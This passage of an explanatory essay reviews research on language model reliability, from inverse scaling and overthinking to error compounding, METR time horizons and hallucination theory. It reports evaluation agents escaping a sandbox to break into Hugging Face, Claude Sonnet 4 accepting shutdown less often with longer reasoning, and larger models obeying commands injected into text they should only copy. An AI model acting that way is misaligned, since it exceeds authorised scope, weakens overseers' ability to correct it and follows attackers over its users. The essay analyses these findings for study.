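*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and more heavily tuned models often gave a wrong answer where smaller ones had declined to answer. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while a larger one answers 95 and gets 30 wrong. The larger model gives 65 correct answers instead of 40, but it also gives 10 more wrong ones, so a user who can't tell which answers are wrong may be worse off.

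In this example, 33 per cent of the small model's answers are wrong, compared with 32 per cent of the larger model's. The change comes from the larger model answering more often. Developers can influence how often a model answers through the answers they reward, so Zhou's finding reflects tuning as well as size.

Newer models still attempt many questions they cannot answer correctly. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested 21 openly released models on factual questions, including some designed to elicit made-up answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each gave faulty answers to 58.6 per cent of the questions, although Wang counts small imprecisions as faults.

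### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Developers now improve models partly by having them think for longer, so an error that grows with thinking time would be a problem for those who expect further training to remove the errors. Gema and colleagues looked for such errors. In one of their questions, you have a board game and a video game, and you are asked how many games you have after being given some irrelevant percentages. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With extended thinking, 2 came up several times in its reasoning as a possible answer, but the reasoning kept returning to the percentages. The model finally multiplied the 13 in "13%" by 2 and answered 26.

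Across 2,500 questions of this kind, Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. When the distraction was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held up well against irrelevant numbers, and it rose with longer reasoning when the distraction was code.

But o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models tended to treat this as the birthday paradox and start on the usual mathematics. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, probably because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

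The researchers measured the effect of longer thinking in two ways. In some tests they told the model how much to think. In others they let it decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the short ones with the long ones. The second method showed larger effects. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 went from 70 per cent correct on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest, a decline that did not appear when the researchers set the amount of thinking. Longer thinking may not have caused these errors, though, because a model that has taken a wrong approach may write more as a result.

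The tests with set amounts of thinking are better evidence of whether longer thinking causes errors, and their results varied by model and task. Gema and colleagues had written the questions to produce failures. Longer thinking made almost no difference on ordinary school arithmetic, including problems with easy distractions.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took a model's written reasoning, cut it off after each step, and added a sentence to the effect that the answer had suddenly come to the model. The model then had to answer from the reasoning so far. This let the researchers find the first step after which it could answer correctly, and check whether it still could after later steps.

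Models that reason about images often reach a correct answer, continue reasoning and end with a wrong one. MM-Eureka, an openly released model of this kind, scored 76.4 per cent on one benchmark, but would have scored 86.0 if it had stopped at its first correct answer every time. The average gain from stopping there was nearly 10 per cent across the models and benchmarks. In 4,842 cases where a model lost a correct answer, most of the errors were mistakes of logic or misreadings of the image, and only a small fraction were errors of calculation.

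Some of these early correct answers may have been lucky. A model that made a fresh random guess among four options at ten points in its reasoning would be right at least once 94 per cent of the time. But if luck explained most of the effect, the effect should be smaller on questions without listed options, where a guess is rarely right. Caldarella and colleagues found that it was larger, with models losing a correct answer on 24 per cent of open questions and 11 per cent of multiple-choice ones.

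Models can't achieve this gain in practice, because they would have to identify which of their answers was correct in order to stop there. Making them stop earlier saved computation but did not prevent this kind of error. Where a verifier exists, it could help by ending the reasoning as soon as an answer passes. For other questions, the result supports LeCun's complaint that more tokens bring more chances to go wrong. It doesn't show that the problem is permanent, since developers could train models to detect more reliably when they have finished.

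### Flattery, overconfidence and human-like biases

Errors of judgement may be harder to remove by scaling, because people make them too. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, tuning rewards agreement, and a more capable model could become better at predicting what a rater wants to hear. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, some models tuned on human ratings were particularly prone to correcting a typo they had been told to copy, so tuning for helpfulness can make a model worse at following instructions.

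Gema and colleagues ran a mild test of flattery in 2025. They gave models the question about counting two objects, but added claims, for example that 90 per cent of models agreed with the user's preference for the answer 4. The models almost always answered 2, however long they reasoned. This is encouraging, but the right answer was obvious. Flattery is a bigger danger when the model's answer is open to doubt, for example when a user disputes its reading of a contract.

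#### Confidence that changes between runs

Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini give a probability for each option on multiple-choice questions instead of choosing one. A model that is uncertain between A and B could then report this consistently by giving each 50 per cent on every run. But on questions that made the models reason for longer, a larger share of their error came from differences between runs. This suggests that they often committed to one answer on one run and another on the next, instead of reporting the same uncertainty each time.

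#### Biases learned from people

The faulty deduction about John's dog is a common human mistake, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that models learned it from text in which people make it. The 2025 models did very well on questions that test for this error. Earlier work had also found that larger models repeated popular falsehoods more often on the TruthfulQA benchmark, but Wei and colleagues report that this trend also reversed in even larger models.

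Another bias was still present in 2025, when Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from details of their daily lives. In the real data, grades depended mostly on hours of study, with a correlation of 0.73. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress, which had little to do with the grades. For one student whose grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 after a little reasoning and 5 after a longer analysis that focused on how exhausted he must be.

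People could easily make the same mistake, since the story about exhaustion is plausible. But when the prompt included other students and their grades, all the models' predictions improved, and for almost all of them longer thinking stopped doing harm. Without those examples, longer thinking gave the models more opportunity to reason their way to a plausible but mistaken theory.

Longer reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to say it accepted being switched off. It gave accepting answers 60 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 47 per cent with a lot. With more reasoning, o3's figure rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. A model's stated preference is also only weak evidence of how it would act.

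### From consistent errors to inconsistent ones

Two models with the same error rate may fail in very different ways. Hägele and colleagues measure the difference with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and we ask a small model four times. It answers 12, 12, 14 and 14. The mean answer is 13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Each answer is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to 10, which is also the average squared distance from the right answer ((4 + 4 + 16 + 16) ÷ 4).

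A larger model outputs 10, 10, 12 and 12. Its mean is 11, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance is still 1, so its total error is 2.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12, 12, 14, 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Larger model | 10, 10, 12, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column incoherence. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its answers are just as tightly grouped as the smaller model's and much more accurate. Incoherence can therefore rise just because consistent errors have shrunk faster than inconsistent ones.

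The researchers asked each question about 30 times. To study the effect of size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, tiny networks learned to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. There too, greater size reduced consistent error (bias) faster than inconsistent error (variance).

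Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

These findings are fairly good news for scaling. Bias fell faster than variance on the hard questions, and bias is harder to deal with because it persists across repeated attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging 32 answers from the larger model would reduce its total error from 2 to about 1.03.

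Averaging works when a developer can ask a question 32 times, but not when an agent has already deleted a file or sent an email. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect many failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents, in which a machine does something senseless and unpredictable. But they think badly chosen training objectives could produce consistent errors even in a very capable model.

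### How bad the worst errors are

An error rate counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling as one error each. Wang tried to measure the difference by scoring answers from 0 for a correct one to 4 for a confident fabrication. He then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means severe errors make up a larger share of all errors.

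DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. In the range where the formula applies, each extra point on the scale made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. Over two points, the factors are about 20 and 175. A hospital choosing between these models would want to know about this difference, which the error rate does not show.

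Wang also reports that b tends to be lower in larger models, so severe errors make up more of their remaining mistakes. The correlation was −0.56 when other models scored the answers and −0.86 when people did. This would be an important result, but it depends on where the fit of the slope begins. With a fixed starting point, the correlation changed sign, to about +0.8. People scored only 519 answers, about 35 per model, which is very few for estimating how common rare errors are. The AI judges scored far more but did not agree well with one another.

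Even if the correlation is real, it concerns the share of errors that are severe, not their number. If a small model makes 1,000 errors, 10 of them severe, and a larger one makes 400, 8 of them severe, the severe share doubles from 1 to 2 per cent even though the number of severe errors falls. Wang's work is a good argument for measuring severity, but not yet good evidence that larger models fail more dangerously.

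### Different models, same mistakes

A common way to catch errors is to ask a second model. This helps only if the models tend to fail on different questions. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and a system takes their majority answer to a yes-or-no question. The majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they all fail on the same questions. In the second case, their agreement will also make the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

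Hägele and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. One is *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues. The Inverse Scaling Prize provides similar evidence, since most of its winning tasks caused trouble for models from several companies, all of which had learned to predict similar kinds of human text.

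The overlap is far from complete. Irrelevant numbers misled Claude Opus 4 much more than o3, so o3 could have caught many of Claude's mistakes on those questions. But a fault shared by every developer's model would fit LeCun's idea of an error category better than a fault found in only one model. Researchers have to compare models question by question to find such shared faults, because two models with equal scores may have failed on entirely different questions.

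### Inputs chosen to cause failure

Average error rates are also misleading when someone is trying to make a model fail. If one input in 10,000 causes a certain failure, an ordinary user may never see it, but an attacker who tries 10,000 different inputs has about a 63 per cent chance of triggering it at least once.

Greater capability can make some attacks easier. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to copy or capitalise a text and ignore any commands inside it. The smallest models couldn't copy the text. Somewhat larger ones did it well, but still larger ones began to obey the commands, because they had become better at following instructions but not good enough at telling whose instructions to follow.

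A single solved example in the prompt reversed the decline in the largest PaLM model. This helps, but the test used fixed inputs, and an attacker can look for new ones after each repair. To show that this kind of error has gone, a developer needs evidence about the worst inputs an attacker is likely to find, which is much harder to get than a good average score.

### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

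In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from outside systems.

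He is right about the sandbox. The agents were meant to be isolated, but they reached an outside company. A properly sealed environment would have prevented the attack, whatever the agents were trying to do.

His claim that the agents did exactly as asked is harder to accept. He was giving an opinion in an interview, which can't settle what they were trying to do. They may have been pursuing an assigned goal, for example if they expected the break-in to improve their evaluation score. But OpenAI had meant to keep them in a sandbox, so it had not authorised an attack on a real company.

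If a manager asks for better sales figures and an employee breaks into a competitor's office to get them, the employee is pursuing the manager's goal. We would still say the employee showed terrible judgement, even if the competitor had left the door unlocked.

LeCun assumes something similar in his own design, where guardrails in the cost module are meant to reject a harmful plan even if nothing outside the system stops it. By that standard, the OpenAI agents lacked an internal check they should have had.

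The agents in the attack also coordinated their actions, which suggests a shared aim. The attack therefore looks more like the exception Hägele and colleagues describe, a consistent error caused by a badly chosen objective, than like the senseless accidents they expect.

One attack can't show whether this kind of error grows or shrinks as models improve. A more capable agent might understand the limits of its task better, but it would also be better at getting around them. To separate these effects, researchers could give successive models the same simulated task, leave the same gap in the sandbox, and count how often each model exploits it.

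## Whether errors accumulate over long outputs

An agent with a 90 per cent chance of working for an hour without a fatal mistake has a 1.5 per cent chance of getting through a 40-hour week without one, if every hour carries the same risk and nothing can undo a mistake. LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, applies this reasoning to tokens. It assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. Each assumption is false for at least some models and tasks, but correcting them doesn't always raise the predicted chance of success.

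### When only some tokens matter

A model summarising a contract is unlikely to go wrong after "on the other", and a clumsy synonym would do no harm. Writing "may" where the contract has "must" could ruin the summary. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k of the n tokens are key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. The rest follow from grammar and nearby words, so their error rate is much lower.

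If an output of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the model never gets the others wrong, the chance of a correct output is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance would be about 0.004 per cent.

Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the language model makes fewer errors. The uniform model implies an average of ten errors in 1,000 tokens, and the two-rate model implies half an error. If all ten fell in the key tokens, each key token would have an error rate of 20 per cent, and the chance of a correct output would fall to 0.001 per cent. So concentrating the errors in a few places doesn't help by itself. The other errors have to be very rare or harmless.

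It also matters how quickly the number of key tokens grows with the length of the output. The table starts from the same 50 key tokens and keeps their error rate at 1 per cent.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 60% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| With the square root of length | 60% | 20% | 0.7% |
| With the logarithm of length | 60% | 51% | 43% |
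| Not at all | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the last three rows to apply, because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. Their evidence includes a study in which about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. But if that proportion stays the same in longer texts, the first row applies, and success still declines exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were a key token.

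The tokens that depend on distant context are also not necessarily the ones where an error is fatal. A wrong digit in a sum can ruin the answer even if everything the language model needed was in the previous line. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings, and that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

Arbuzov and colleagues offer more direct evidence in their later paper, *The Architecture of Errors*. DeepSeek-R1 still solved more than 10 per cent of problems that required 130 reasoning operations, and they write that no reasonable constant error rate could explain this. But a constant error rate of about 1.8 per cent per operation would give about 10 per cent (0.982¹³⁰ ≈ 0.1). Error rates very likely vary from token to token, but this result doesn't rule out exponential decline.

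### When a model can recover

Brando Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* presents an alternative model in which errors are not permanent. A system is either on track or off track. At each step, it goes off track with probability e if it is on track, and returns with probability r if it is off track.

Let e be 1 per cent and r be 10 per cent, and let x be the long-run share of steps on track. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

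0.01 × x = 0.10 × (1 − x)

This gives x = 0.10 ÷ 0.11, or about 91 per cent. A system that starts on track approaches this level within about 50 steps and stays there. If r is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula and x falls to zero.

The 91 per cent is the chance of being on track at a given step, not the chance of an error-free output. Over 1,000 steps, this system would leave the track about nine times and stay off it for about ten steps each time. Its chance of never leaving is still 0.004 per cent. These departures may not matter in a mathematical proof if the system deletes its wrong turns before handing in the result, but they matter a great deal if it emails a client during one of them.

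Miranda proposes testing this model on a system with a proof checker, which would flag the language model's errors. He doesn't give a measured value for r, so the 91 per cent is only an illustration. But under his model, LeCun's critics need to measure the recovery rate, because a low error rate delays failure, while a decent recovery rate can stop the decline.

### A test with simple addition

Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured errors on a task that required no outside knowledge or planning (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

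Before running the test, they rearranged the compounding formula. If p is the chance of getting one step right, then the number of steps a model can complete without error, with probability s, is:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy on one step | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

Each of the last three improvements doubles the length of task the model can complete. On a test of single steps, though, they would look tiny, and an observer might conclude that scaling had stopped working, which is the illusion in the paper's title. The calculation uses LeCun's own assumptions, so the formula behind his pessimism about long outputs also implies that small gains in accuracy are very valuable.

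The main experiment tested versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, so scale improved reliability even though the task required no extra knowledge.

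### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the conversation might have become harder to process as it grew, or that the models might have been copying the pattern of their own mistakes.

To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the whole history was correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation alone hardly affected them. But their accuracy fell as the proportion of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not eliminate it.

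The likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. If a transcript is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model a few correct examples to imitate.

Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless output, because it has no effect until the model makes its first mistake. The harm comes afterwards, when the model has to recover. In Miranda's model, if self-conditioning cut the recovery rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent per step, the share of time the system is on track would fall from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

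#### What thinking models changed

Self-conditioning disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model started each turn fairly fresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

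Removing old turns also helped a model that was not using thinking. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. It would be less suitable for a programming task where the user explained an important requirement at the start.

The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six words. The thinking models of 2025 did far better. The last column of the table shows the constant error rate that would produce each result.

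| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

This is strong evidence against a simple reading of the compounding argument. A thinking model writes many more tokens than a model that answers immediately, so if every token carried the same risk of error, thinking should have made the answers worse. Instead, it let models complete much longer tasks.

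The test is narrow, though. In principle, a network could learn to add a list of numbers without working through them in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the single-turn test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to shortcut. Thinking helped a lot there too. They also read descriptions of failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks, and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step was the first mistake.

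### Whether models can correct themselves unaided

Models sometimes recover from errors without help. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a Llama 3 model the false statement that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. The model continued, "Wait, no that's not true," and named Facebook. In other runs it carried on as though he headed a different technology company. This is weak evidence, because it involves a single planted error that nearly everyone would notice, but it shows that a wrong token does not always make the rest of the output wrong.

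A model may recover more easily from mistakes that people often make and correct in writing. The internet has plenty of typing errors followed by sensible text. Published proofs rarely include the author's mistakes, so they give a model few examples of how to recover from one. Reinforcement learning could provide some of these examples, because the model trains on its own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

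Telling a model to check its work has produced mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total before each new turn, Gemma3 models using a chain of thought improved at first. But the checking used up their context sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. A model that rechecks its work may fix wrong answers but also spoil correct ones. If it starts with 90 right answers out of 100, then fixes three wrong ones but spoils four right ones, it ends up with 89. The more answers it gets right at first, the more it can spoil. This fits the finding by Caldarella and colleagues that models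 often reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they continue reasoning.

When a verifier such as a proof checker is available, how often a model recovers from its errors depends only on how often it finds a valid answer, because it doesn't have to judge whether it succeeded. No such checker exists for an essay or a business plan, so the evidence for reliable recovery is much weaker there.

### A theorem that long reasoning must collapse

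In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) argues mathematically that reasoning without outside help must fail if it goes on long enough. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the right conclusion minus the probability of the wrong one, given the model's current internal state. If these probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent, the advantage is 0.9. At zero, the state no longer favours either conclusion.

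The theorem puts a limit on the advantage after L steps:

advantage after L steps ≤ initial advantage × ηᴸ

The number η (eta) is less than 1 and measures how much of a right line of reasoning's advantage over a wrong one remains after each step. If η is 0.99 and the initial advantage is 0.9, the advantage must fall below 0.1 after about 219 steps.

The proof mostly consists of multiplying by η repeatedly, so it depends on the assumption that a model loses a fixed share of this difference at every step. Liao writes that he does not derive this assumption. It might hold for a message whispered down a line of people who each mishear a little of it, but a language model can reread its earlier text exactly, even an "x = 7" it wrote a thousand tokens ago.

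Even if the assumption is true, the theorem doesn't give a value for η. If η were 0.999999, the limit in the same example would be about 2.2 million steps, which is enough for many useful jobs. So the theorem is compatible with models that fail after a page and with models that can write a long book.

One of Liao's experiments simulates an agent that has to find a single correct sequence of actions with no feedback until the end. With four possible actions and ten steps, guessing would take about a million attempts on average, but only about 80 with a checkpoint after every two steps. This demonstrates the value of checkpoints well, but the exponential difficulty comes from the design of the task, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a language model loses track of its reasoning. Liao also reports sudden drops in performance in text-based games, which fit the theorem but could have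 other causes.

The theorem applies only to a single uninterrupted line of reasoning, without backtracking or outside evidence. Liao proposes dividing the work into shorter segments and consolidating the results between them. An agent that runs tests after each change already does something similar. Even on Liao's terms, the result supports building systems with checkpoints rather than giving up language models.

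### What time horizons show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models do on longer tasks, most of them in software. It times people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. METR at first found that this horizon doubled about every seven months, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

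The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 per cent of three-hour tasks.

This can be tested, because a constant failure rate fixes the relation between a model's horizons:

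80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 289 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, therefore predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. Under Ord's model, Claude would have succeeded on about 94 per cent of 27-minute tasks. It succeeded on about 80 per cent, so it failed roughly three times as often as predicted.

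#### Why the gap is so wide

The tasks may differ in kind. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 hours on half the tasks in a test, which suit it well, and 30 minutes on the other half, which suit it badly. Each half follows Ord's model exactly. Over the whole test, the 50 per cent horizon is about two hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18 instead of the 0.32 expected from a single half-life. Most failures on short tasks would then come from work the model is bad at rather than from small risks adding up. This would fit the idea of error categories better than the compounding formula.

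The risk could instead fall as a task goes on. An agent that misreads the instructions fails however short the task is, but one that understands them and chooses a sensible method may face fairly little risk after that.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the original suite has the same flat stretch, an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes lies near the upper end of it, where a slightly lower success rate could make the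 horizon much shorter.

The logistic curve that METR fits to its results may also contribute. METR reads the two horizons off this curve rather than observing them directly, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. A logistic curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons gives a 31 per cent success rate on tasks four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, while a constant failure rate gives 6 per cent. Results on tasks of about 19 hours would show which figure is more accurate, but METR has had the most trouble measuring performance on long tasks.

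The gap is evidence against a constant failure rate, but it isn't good news for someone who needs a reliable agent. A headline horizon of nearly five hours corresponded to an 80 per cent horizon of less than half an hour, and even an 80 per cent success rate would be too low for many jobs.

#### Newer horizons and their limits

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find where a model's success drops to 50 per cent, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. It had too few such tasks, so the apparent jump over earlier models may be partly a statistical accident.

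METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve on tasks that software can check, but they were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

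Very few of the original tasks also carried a heavy penalty for a single mistake, which Witkin points out METR itself listed as a difference from real work. An agent can run a program, see it crash and repair it. A long horizon on such tasks shows that agents can keep making progress when they have feedback, so it is evidence of their ability to recover from errors as much as to avoid them. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform in a long negotiation, where a careless promise can't be withdrawn.

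Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI. He finds that the 80 per cent horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. The data cover only five months at one company, and staff may have given the agents harder jobs over that time. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent can do office jobs as long as its benchmark horizon.

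### Whether a finite list of fixes is enough

The compounding argument assumes that errors occur at a steady rate. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors are more like a list of recurring faults, which engineers can fix one by one. They limit this claim to a fixed setting, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with the same tools and the same standard for a good review.

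Their first proposition concerns open-ended use. If new kinds of failure keep appearing and earlier fixes don't cover them, no finite list of fixes can cover every kind. This is nearly true by definition. It also concerns the worst case, since the uncovered failures might be so rare that few users ever meet one. Still, it fits LeCun's point about the long tail of questions that nobody trained the model to answer.

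The second proposition is more useful. Suppose a fixed setting has C kinds of failure, and the model gets difficult decisions wrong at rate e. To bring that rate down to a target ε, engineers need to fix only the m most common kinds, where:

m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

With 17 kinds of failure, reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would take ten fixes. The formula assumes that each fix eliminates one kind of failure and that a few kinds account for most of the errors. On the formula's curve, the five most common kinds would cover 57 per cent of failures. The five largest ErrorAtlas categories listed earlier add up to about 54 per cent, so the curve is at least roughly right for the five most common kinds.

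The 2 per cent applies to each difficult decision, so errors still compound, though over decisions rather than tokens. An output with 50 such decisions would have only a 36 per cent chance of being free of errors (0.98⁵⁰). Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a strict target for whole outputs requires fixing nearly everything on the list.

Some of their evidence that failures cluster is also weaker than it looks. They cite a study in which two types of error, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86 per cent of failures on a coding benchmark. A NameError has a fairly specific cause, usually an undefined name. But in these tests an AssertionError generally means only that the program gave the wrong output. A misread instruction, a bad algorithm or an arithmetic slip can each produce one, so the label may cover many causes that need different fixes.

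#### The cost of finding rare failures

Arbuzov and colleagues also estimate how hard it is to extend the list. They assume that the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined:

number of kinds ≈ A + σ × ln(number of failures)

With their preferred value of σ (sigma), 1.85, finding five more kinds requires about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. A team that found its first kinds in 1,000 failures would need about 15,000 to find the next five. These figures assume that discovery proceeds as fast as their formula allows, and if it is slower, more failures are needed.

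The value 1.85 comes from a single data point. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories from roughly 10,000 failures, and 17 ÷ ln(10,000) is about 1.85. Other studies of errors give values as low as 0.87, at which finding five more kinds would require over 300 times as many failures. The number of categories also depends on how finely someone divides them. If the judge model behind ErrorAtlas had split every category in two, σ would double, and finding five more kinds would require about four times as many failures instead of 15. In Beesetty's experiment, changing the order of the categories nearly tripled the share of one of them, which suggests that such choices can matter a lot.

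ErrorAtlas also spans many subjects, whereas the second proposition requires a fixed setting. A better test would sort larger and larger samples of one deployed system's failures by the same rules, and plot the number of kinds found against sample size. If the curve levelled off, engineers could reasonably hope to cover every kind. If it kept rising, the system would have a long tail of errors even with its tools and tasks fixed. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has published such a curve for any list of language model errors.

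## Whether fabricated facts can be trained away

Invented facts are a good test of whether training can remove a category of error, because researchers have a fairly detailed theory of what causes them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

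Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes some fabrication unavoidable and that later training fails to remove it because most tests reward guessing. LeCun has instead blamed a lack of common sense and the way models write one token at a time.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

A model trained only on true statements will still write some false ones. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. A pretrained model gives every statement a probability, so we can use it to classify statements, accepting those above a cutoff as true and rejecting the rest.

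They set the cutoff at 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They then imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. If V is the number of true statements, then:

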